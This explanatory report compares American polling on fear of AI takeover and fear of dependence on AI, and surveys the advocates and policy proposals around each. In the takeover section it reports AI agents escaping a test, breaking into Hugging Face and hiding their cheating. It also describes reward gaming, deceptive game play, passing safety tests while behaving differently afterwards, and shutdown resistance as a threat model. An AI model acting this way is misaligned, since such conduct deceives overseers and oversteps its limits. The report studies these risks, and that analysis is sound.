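# Fear of AI takeover and fear of dependence on AI: how political and generational groups divide

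## The two fears and how surveys measure them

Half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). People who are concerned can have different dangers in mind. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control and turn on humanity. Others fear that people will gradually hand so much over to AI that they lose skills, relationships and the power to decide for themselves.

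Even with many polls available, it is hard to assign each fear to a party or a generation. The share of Americans who appear to hold one of these fears can vary severalfold with the wording of the question, and some gaps between groups are no larger than chance would produce.

### What each fear covers

Takeover fear is the fear that AI systems will act against people of their own accord, escape human control or end humanity. The polling firm YouGov has asked about the most extreme version several times. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The question doesn't specify how AI would do this, so someone who expects a government to start a catastrophic war with AI weapons can answer "very concerned" without believing that an AI system would ever act on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) includes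 a question that came closer to measuring takeover fear. It asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and most Americans said they worried about that.

Dependence fear is the fear that relying on AI will weaken people's skills, relationships and ability to decide for themselves. Pew's 2025 survey asked about each of these. In it, 53% of adults said more AI in society would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% said it would improve it. The split was 50% to 5% for forming meaningful relationships, 40% to 19% for making difficult decisions and 38% to 29% for solving problems. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* covered 12 human capacities, and more people expected harm than improvement in every one over the next ten years.

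YouGov (2025) measured both fears in a June 2025 survey of adult citizens. It found that 50% were very concerned that AI would increase human dependency on technology, about three times the 16% who were very concerned that it would end the human race. Including those who were somewhat concerned, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

Misuse fear is the fear that people, companies or governments will use AI to harm or control others. It resembles takeover fear in the size of the disaster but differs in who causes it, and poll questions often combine the two. For example, in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 63% of 2,000 adults agreed that AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave two examples, developing weapons of mass destruction and "blackmailing users". Developing weapons is clearly misuse, but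 blackmailing users sounds more like something an AI system does by itself, so a "yes" could express either fear.

Many people worry about AI for reasons other than a takeover or a loss of human ability, such as unemployment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 58% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years.

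### How wording moves the extinction totals

Between August 2025 and September 2026, pollsters got totals of 73%, 27% and 16%, each of which could carelessly be described as the share of Americans who fear extinction by AI.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of people said very and 35% said somewhat. The 27% comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument, discussed in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. It is the share of 3,008 registered voters who said between May 29 and June 3 that human extinction because of AI was likely. Only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The 16% comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which let people pick up to three possible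 causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26%, an asteroid with 22% and "Robots / artificial intelligence" with 16%.

These answers need not conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5% may reasonably be very concerned, because everyone's life is at stake. But they would not call extinction likely, and might well name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of AI. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, pointed out that people could take YouGov's concern question to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture.

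In an April 2023 survey of 2,444 adults, Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely AI was to cause extinction and what the most likely cause of extinction was. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Only 4% picked AI as the single most likely cause. In a YouGov poll from the same period that set no time limit, 44% called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely. These figures are too old to describe current opinion, but they are still useful for understanding the effect of wording. The 22% and the 4% came from the same survey, so differences in date or sample cannot explain the gap between them.

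The three recent totals are harder to compare because they come from different firms, populations and months, and Quinnipiac polled after a run of alarming news. YouGov's surveys avoid most of these problems. The 43% who were concerned and the 16% who picked AI from the list both come from its opt-in panel, about seven weeks apart in the summer of 2025. No obvious event in those weeks would have cut the fear by more than half, so the form of the question probably explains most of the difference.

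The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% is harder to explain. News may have raised the later figure, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reported concern below 73% among both liberals and conservatives. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" human survival is also a weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end" of the human race. The surveys also differ in how many people expressed no view. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents fell outside its four answers, compared with about 14% in a similar YouGov survey of February and March 2026. Leaving those people out would raise YouGov's share by about seven points, a small part of the gap.

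That same YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race and did not name AI. 41% were concerned, almost the same share as for AI the previous June. Perhaps people thought of AI anyway, or perhaps the question measures a general unease about technology that has little to do with beliefs about AI.

| What respondents answered | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
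| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
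| Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

A comparison between parties or generations therefore has to use the same question for each group. If one poll finds that 60% of Democrats are "concerned" and another finds that 25% of Republicans think extinction is "likely", the two figures don't show how the parties differ.

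### The events of 2026

The date of a survey matters more than usual in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and by early October the person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also quit. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. New polls soon followed. On September 16, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both reported new polling, and the second linked it to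 warnings from industry figures. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came after a week of such warnings, and Quinnipiac mentioned "rogue AI agents" when introducing its results. The Argument finished its interviews before any of these events, and Annenberg finished on July 19, so neither survey reflects the September news.

### Who answers, and in what form

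Researchers draw a probability sample at random from the population. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives the usual standard, that every household in the sampling frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, starts from a list that covers about 97% of American households and recruits people by mail, email, telephone and home visits. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, and Annenberg also uses a probability-based panel. For its May survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers.

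An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. YouGov pays people who sign up to take surveys, selects among them so that the group resembles the adult population, and then weights the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others until the sample matches known totals for traits such as age, sex, education and past vote. This often works well, but weighting can only correct for traits the pollster has measured. People who join an online panel may well be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could shift the answers about AI. Opt-in results are still useful. A trend within one panel is fairly safe evidence, since whatever bias the panel has will probably be there each time. A small difference between an opt-in poll and a telephone poll is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

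Most of the questions above let people rate each worry separately, so a person can rate every one of them high. A forced-choice question makes people pick one, which shows which worry comes first but not how strong the others are. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 33% chose the agents. That figure doesn't measure how many Americans fear an AI takeover, since 73% in the same poll were concerned about human survival.

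In an open-ended question, respondents answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories afterward. Pew used one to ask the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high why they did so. The most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Because respondents had no list to choose from, this is good evidence that dependence comes readily to mind. It is weaker evidence that they dismiss a takeover, since people tend to write down only a thought or two and may leave out a fear they would have endorsed on a list. The ranking of concerns also depends on how researchers define the categories, because a broad category collects more answers than a narrow one.

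### How large a gap between groups has to be

Polls usually print a single margin of error, for the whole sample. A subgroup figure, such as the result for Republicans or for adults under 30, rests on fewer interviews and has a wider margin. Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026 publishes enough detail to work it out. The formula for a 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × 0.25 / n)

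where n is the number of people in the group. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an answer that splits the group evenly, which is where chance variation is greatest. The design effect measures how much precision the survey loses through weighting and other departures from a simple random draw. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for its 1,320 respondents, so the sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. The formula then gives ±3.5 points, in line with the ±3.48 that Annenberg prints.

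The sample included 213 adults under 30. Putting 213 in place of 1,320 gives ±8.7 points. If 50% of that group express a fear, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 41% to 59%. For the 289 people aged 65 and over the margin is ±7.5. To compare the two groups, square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

√(8.7² + 7.5²) ≈ 11.5

A gap between the youngest and oldest adults has to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The threshold for a gap between parties is about 7.5 points because those samples are larger, with 643 Democrats (margin of error ±5.0 points) and 515 Republicans (±5.6).

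Some of the gaps in Annenberg's results are well above these thresholds. Among adults under 30, 51% expected AI to harm education and skill development, compared with 29% of those 65 and over, a gap of 22 points. The 8-point gap between the same age groups on personal privacy (72% and 64%) could be due to chance. So could the 5-point gap between the shares of Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) who expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative.

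The thresholds are approximate because they apply the full sample's design effect to each subgroup. Weights may vary more among young adults than among older ones, for instance if young adults are harder to recruit and the few who respond have to represent many. The design effect for young adults would then be larger than 1.67 and the margin wider. The risk of finding a false gap also grows with the number of comparisons. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life across its two 2026 surveys, and a 95% standard produces roughly one false gap in every 20 comparisons where no real difference exists. A gap that barely exceeds the threshold on one question is therefore less reliable than one that appears on several.

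Polls from opt-in panels also report margins of error. YouGov gave ±3.8 points for the 1,128 people who saw its list of extinction causes, which the formula above reproduces with a design effect of about 1.7. This margin covers only chance variation and the precision lost to weighting. Differences between volunteers and everyone else add further error, and no formula gives its size.

### Age, cohort and period

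A real gap between young and old could have more than one cause. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. People starting a career may worry about different things than retirees do, and their worries will change as they get older. A cohort effect is shared by people born in the same years and stays with them as they age. A period effect comes from the time of the survey and can shift everyone's views at once, though not always by the same amount. A single survey cannot distinguish an age effect from a cohort effect, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born around 2001.

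Gallup (2026) has asked for several years whether AI does more harm than good. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who said more harm was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The age bracket stayed the same, so people growing older cannot explain the rise. New cohorts cannot explain it either. The bracket spans 12 birth years, and only two of them were replaced between 2024 and 2026. Even if everyone who left had rejected the statement and everyone who arrived had agreed with it, the share would have risen by about 17 points, but it rose by 20. Sampling error makes these figures imprecise, but most of the change must have come from young adults changing their minds, which makes it a period effect.

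That period effect was stronger among the young. In 2023 adults under 30 were less negative than the public as a whole (30% against 40%), but by 2026 they were more negative (47% against 39%). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on interviews from June 2026, also found that young adults' concern was still rising. No survey can yet show whether people now in their twenties will stay this wary into middle age, as a true generational difference would require.

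Interviewing the same people again also shows how stable their answers are. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both the spring and the summer of 2026. Over those four months, the average opinion about AI's expected effect on the country barely changed, but individual answers changed a good deal more. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people seem to lack firm views on AI, or to form them when an interviewer asks.

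## The case for putting takeover first, and who makes it

Unlike many survey respondents, people who campaign against an AI takeover have worked out their views in detail, and they make much the same argument whether they are on the left, on the right or inside the AI companies. They say that developers are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and that nobody can reliably set or check those systems' goals. If such a system acted against humanity, people might never regain control, so campaigners conclude that preventing this should come before other worries about AI.

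### The argument

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) explains how superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, could arise. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He describes AI systems of the time as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. A system that matched the best humans in capability, generality and autonomy could replace people wholesale. Progress could continue from there, since machines could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups more effective than any human organization.

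Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this process sped up around the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributes the change mainly to recursive self-improvement, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and warns that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

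Great ability is a threat only in a system that doesn't reliably do what people intend. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, gave several reasons to doubt that AI systems would be reliable in this way. Developers can't specify everything they care about, so they train systems on something they can measure. In one boat-racing game, an AI trained this way learned to circle around collecting points and never finished the race. Goals may also drift. Some people first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake, and an AI system that keeps learning could come to pursue resources or influence in the same way. Power helps with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve much once its operators switch it off. A capable system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even if no one designed it to.

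Testing might not reveal any of this. The Center for AI Safety compares the problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, because a system that recognizes a safety test could behave well during it and differently afterward. The center also cites Meta's CICERO, an AI that played the board game Diplomacy and made false promises to its allies, even though Meta had trained it to be honest.

People who put takeover first argue that it could not be undone. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and aerosol sprays long before scientists found that they were depleting the ozone layer, but governments still had time to phase them out. An AI system that could outthink its operators might prevent them from correcting their mistake, and after an extinction nobody would be left to try. On this view, even a modest probability of takeover would justify a great deal of caution. Jacob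 Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said, "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*).

This ranking is less well supported than the steps before it. The Center for AI Safety itself lists deliberate misuse, races between rivals and accidents alongside "rogue AIs", with separate remedies for each. It also warns that governments could use AI for lasting oppression, which might be hard to reverse too. A person who puts takeover first has to believe it is reasonably likely as well as irreversible, and people who accept every step as possible can still disagree about how likely it is.

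Advocates had to rely heavily on board games and analogies until the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a real case. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

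The incident closely fits the claims about flawed goals and deception. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power in general, because the agents broke in for the sake of a particular test. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the outcome he fears would fall far short of human extinction.

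### A coalition from Bannon to Sanders

The broadest public expression of the argument is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement had more than 29,000 signatures when Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, reported on it that week. Within weeks it had about 65,000, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

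*Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed the call for a prohibition, along with the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and several evangelical leaders. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and a papal adviser on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said of the signatories, "What they agree on, of course, is that they're all human," as quoted by AIChief.

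But someone could sign the statement without fearing takeover, because the paragraph introducing it mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedom, dignity and control as well as extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited extinction when he signed. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "turn us all into slop junkies", which is closer to a fear of dependence. Tegmark also overstated the institute's polling when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In that poll, 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, but the other 95% did not necessarily all oppose a race. A more direct result was that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

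On the populist right, the Alliance for Secure AI has made the argument at greater length. Brendan Steinhauser, an early organizer of the conservative Tea Party movement, leads the nonprofit, which began work in June 2025. In The Village Voice's *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, an article credited to the Alliance, he says of machines smarter than people, "This is not science fiction anymore." But takeover is only part of the group's message. In International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, Steinhauser says few people ask "what we might be giving up along the way". The group also tracks layoffs linked to AI and accuses Meta and OpenAI of failing to protect children, according to the encyclopedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. Though on the right, it has opposed Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

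In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, cited experts' warnings of catastrophe in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). The bill would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Bannon has also campaigned against data centers. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law.

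Some of the starkest warnings have come from inside the companies. In July, AI company employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signer, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming growth in AI's abilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12. Elon Musk responded "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing development (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026).

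### Who is to blame, and who would suffer

All of these groups picture an AI system doing the damage, but they blame different people for letting it happen. The Center for AI Safety mostly blames competition. In its account, each company or country rushes because it expects its rivals to, and a careful developer falls behind. Everyone is a potential victim, including whoever wins the race. Aguirre argues in a later study, *Control Inversion*, that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers.

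Sanders makes the conflict more personal by blaming "AI oligarchs", and says a handful of them can't be allowed to decide humanity's future. In his account, "the American people and people throughout the world" have had no say. This adds a second grievance to the fear of takeover, because even a system that worked as intended would leave its owners with enormous power. Casar focuses more on the security, freedom and lives of Americans.

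The Alliance for Secure AI also blames large technology companies, but it focuses especially on workers and children. The evangelical signers of the 2025 statement add a moral objection. One of them, Johnnie Moore, called creating superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Bannon's signature puts him in this coalition but doesn't show which of these reasons matters most to him.

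Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". He also fears that authoritarian governments would gain the lead if democracies stopped developing AI. He thinks too little AI would harm people too, and in the September essay he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Because he sees harm both in developing AI and in holding it back, he has reason to prefer a slower pace to a ban.

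### From the fear to policy

| Who | Ban or delay | Testing and oversight | Power to stop a system | International action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the 2025 statement | Prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Method left open | Method left open | Method left open |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place | Monitoring at every stage of a system's life | Removal of dangerous capabilities; destruction of any superintelligence | Agreements to prevent it anywhere; export controls |
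| Amodei | No general pause; a legal waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Mandatory outside tests; evaluators inside companies | A government agency able to block or withdraw models | Coordination with China; export controls |
| Center for AI Safety (2023) | No high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure, unless developers prove safety | Outside teams hunting for hazards; proof of safety before release | Fail-safe design | Agreements with verification and enforcement |

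The 2025 statement's ban is much narrower than the other ban in the table. It concerns systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how a regulator read "broad range", this could include AI that companies already sell. The summary separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

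Companies that broke the bill's ban on superintelligence would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The ban has no end date, whereas the statement's prohibition would end if both its conditions were met. Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The takeover argument gives a reason to distrust testing before release, since a system that can recognize a test could pass by behaving well only until it ends. Changes to Amodei's proposals during 2026 partly address this problem. In June he called for mandatory testing on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reported that he modeled this on aircraft inspection. By September he also wanted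 outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that they could examine how developers train a model as well as how the finished model performs. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.

The dispute over pausing is about what developers would do with the time and who would keep building. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day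 version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

A slowdown in one country could hand the lead to another, so nearly everyone in this debate proposes something international. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere. Amodei welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents, though he doubts how far democracies can verify an authoritarian state's compliance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Schmidt and Wang rely less on trust. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which a government would hold back from a reckless bid for AI dominance because it would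 expect rivals to sabotage the project.

That strategy fits awkwardly with the center's earlier warning that AI races endanger everyone. In 2025 its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, drew on the strategy in recommendations to the Trump administration. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* urged the United States to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". Perhaps the fund thinks American leadership makes agreements easier to enforce, but it could also encourage the rivalry that the center blames for careless development.

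### Self-interest and speculation

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Conservatives are suspicious too. Terry's National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described him as asking the government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier AI company, and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

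Much of the case for regulation survives Karpf's objection. He agrees that a race among unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He is therefore closer to Sanders, who wants a federal agency to take charge, than to someone who thinks the danger is invented.

Coxon answered the charge of hype when he left Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote of his former colleagues' belief that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. That admission would be strange in marketing, which suggests he was sincere. Anthropic's delay to its next model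 is weaker evidence of sincerity. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt the company much.

Self-interest also can't explain the whole coalition. Sanders and Casar want to dissolve companies that build superintelligence, a proposal no AI company would fund to promote itself. Still, the motives of people who fear a takeover don't determine how likely one is.

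Skeptics can point out that the worst steps in the takeover scenario haven't happened. Anthropic itself wrote of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it is "not inevitable". The Center for AI Safety replies that new abilities can emerge suddenly during training, so developers could pass a dangerous threshold without knowing it. Russell argues that companies should have to show that the technology is safe before building it, because their own developers see a significant chance of extinction. His argument is more persuasive for mandatory testing than for a permanent ban on systems that match people across many tasks. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, testing would have caused some expense and delay, while a ban could also have prevented the medical advances that Amodei hopes for.

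## The case for putting dependence first, and who makes it

People who put dependence first can accept much of what skeptics of an AI takeover say. Their argument holds even if no AI system ever deceives its makers or resists shutdown, because it concerns what happens to people when AI does what they ask and does it well.

### How convenience could turn into dependence

The argument starts with the idea that people can become dependent on AI through choices that each make sense. A student short of time lets a chatbot draft an essay, and the essay is fine. By the next assignment the student has had less practice, so the chatbot's help is more useful. After a few years the student may be unable to write a decent essay alone, though nobody forced them to use the chatbot.

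Employers can go through a similar cycle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one part of it "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and companies have less reason to teach it. Skills can therefore decline before AI is good enough to replace them, and the decline makes AI more necessary.

In the last step, people lose the ability to refuse. Even someone who has kept every skill may find that employers, schools and friends have organized themselves around AI, so going without it means missing out. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system, which has little to do with liking lawyers.

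People can also become emotionally dependent on a particular AI system. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, one user wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight," according to Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*. Others mourned a "therapist" or a "mother". Such posts show that these attachments exist but not how common they are, since people who hardly noticed the change had little reason to write about it.

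### Lost skills

The argument concerns lost skills, replaced relationships, and decisions handed to machines. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican offices issued under Pope Francis, discusses all three.

The Vatican warns that although AI is meant to take over dull tasks, it often makes workers keep pace with machines, and can strip them of skills and leave them with rigid, repetitive jobs. In schools, the Vatican objects that many AI systems give students answers when they could prompt them to find their own. Heavy use could leave students less able to do some things independently. The Vatican still thinks AI's tailored help and quick feedback could be valuable in the classroom, especially where teachers are scarce, as long as a student also has a real relationship with a teacher.

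These warnings rest mainly on the Vatican's view that education should form a person's capacity to reason and to reach the truth, not on measurements of how much skill AI users have lost, which the note doesn't provide. By that standard, a student who hands in a better essay but did none of the thinking has lost something, even if the chatbot never fails. If an essay were only a product, losing the ability to write one would be a problem only when the chatbot was unavailable or wrong.

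### Replaced relationships

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage, concentrates on relationships. In its *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*, Grant Bailey and Michael Toscano argue that love between people forms families and, through children, builds the future. They accuse technology companies of exploiting the need for love, and expect them to find their biggest markets where marriage is already weak, which in the United States often means poorer communities. In *A Future for the Family*, a broader conservative manifesto, Toscano, Littlejohn and colleagues (2025) warn that new technology could make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary".

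In *Secret Soulmates*, a study published jointly by the institute and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) explain why they call a romance with a chatbot "counterfeit". Long relationships benefit people partly because both partners have to give something, settle their differences and plan together, whereas an AI companion needs nothing in return. The user seems to control the conversation, but the researchers call this sense of control "contrived" because developers design companions to nudge users toward compulsive attachment and longer use.

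Researchers found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Of these users, 56% wished conversations with their real partner were more like those with the AI. Users also tended to have less stable relationships. In a heading, the researchers go further and write that such chatbots "decrease the stability" of real relationships. But their data come from a single point in time, and they acknowledge that people in unhappy relationships may be the ones who turn to AI.

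Many of these users felt positive about their AI companions and had few reservations. The researchers conclude that young adults often fail to see the emotional implications. They may be right, but if contentment is treated as a failure to see the harm, no report from a contented user can be evidence against the theory. A better test would be a study that followed couples from before one partner started using an AI companion.

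Groups on the center and left that campaign about how companies design technology make a similar criticism. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy*, Zak Stein argues that AI systems exploit people's capacity to form bonds, much as social media exploited their attention. The organization considers exploiting attachment more dangerous than exploiting attention. It argues that people learn to handle their emotions and become resilient through relationships, but not through one with an AI companion that never tires of them or contradicts them.

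Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, has supplied some of the most widely used figures on teenagers. Davidson's *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2026) reports the nonprofit's 2025 finding that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Bailey and Toscano cite another of the nonprofit's findings, that a third of teenagers had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person. The conservative institute and the child-safety group evidently worry about much the same behavior.

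People can use an AI companion without depending on it. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in a survey of the United States and Britain had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. The share reporting an emotional bond with an AI system was highest among those aged 25 to 34, at under 10%. Some people use chatbots to practice talking to other people. The legal scholar Clare Huntington, in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, thinks companions could reduce loneliness and help people who can't get mental health treatment, but could also be addictive and make loneliness worse. Companions could help some people and harm others.

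In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV returned to these concerns in an encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) mentions the encyclical's warnings about children, screens and people who use chatbots as therapists or in place of friends. Dan Rober, a professor of Catholic studies, told Axios that these warnings could appeal to people well beyond the Church. The philosopher Mirela Oliva read the letter more as a call to shape AI around human dignity than as a rejection of it.

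### Decisions handed to machines

The Vatican objects to delegating decisions to AI because of a distinction Pope Francis drew. A machine makes a technical choice among options, using set criteria or statistics, whereas people can decide "in their hearts" and answer for what they decide. In the Vatican's view, people who follow an AI system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated, so decisions about a patient's treatment must always stay with a human being. More accurate AI wouldn't remove this objection, since it concerns who is responsible for the patient.

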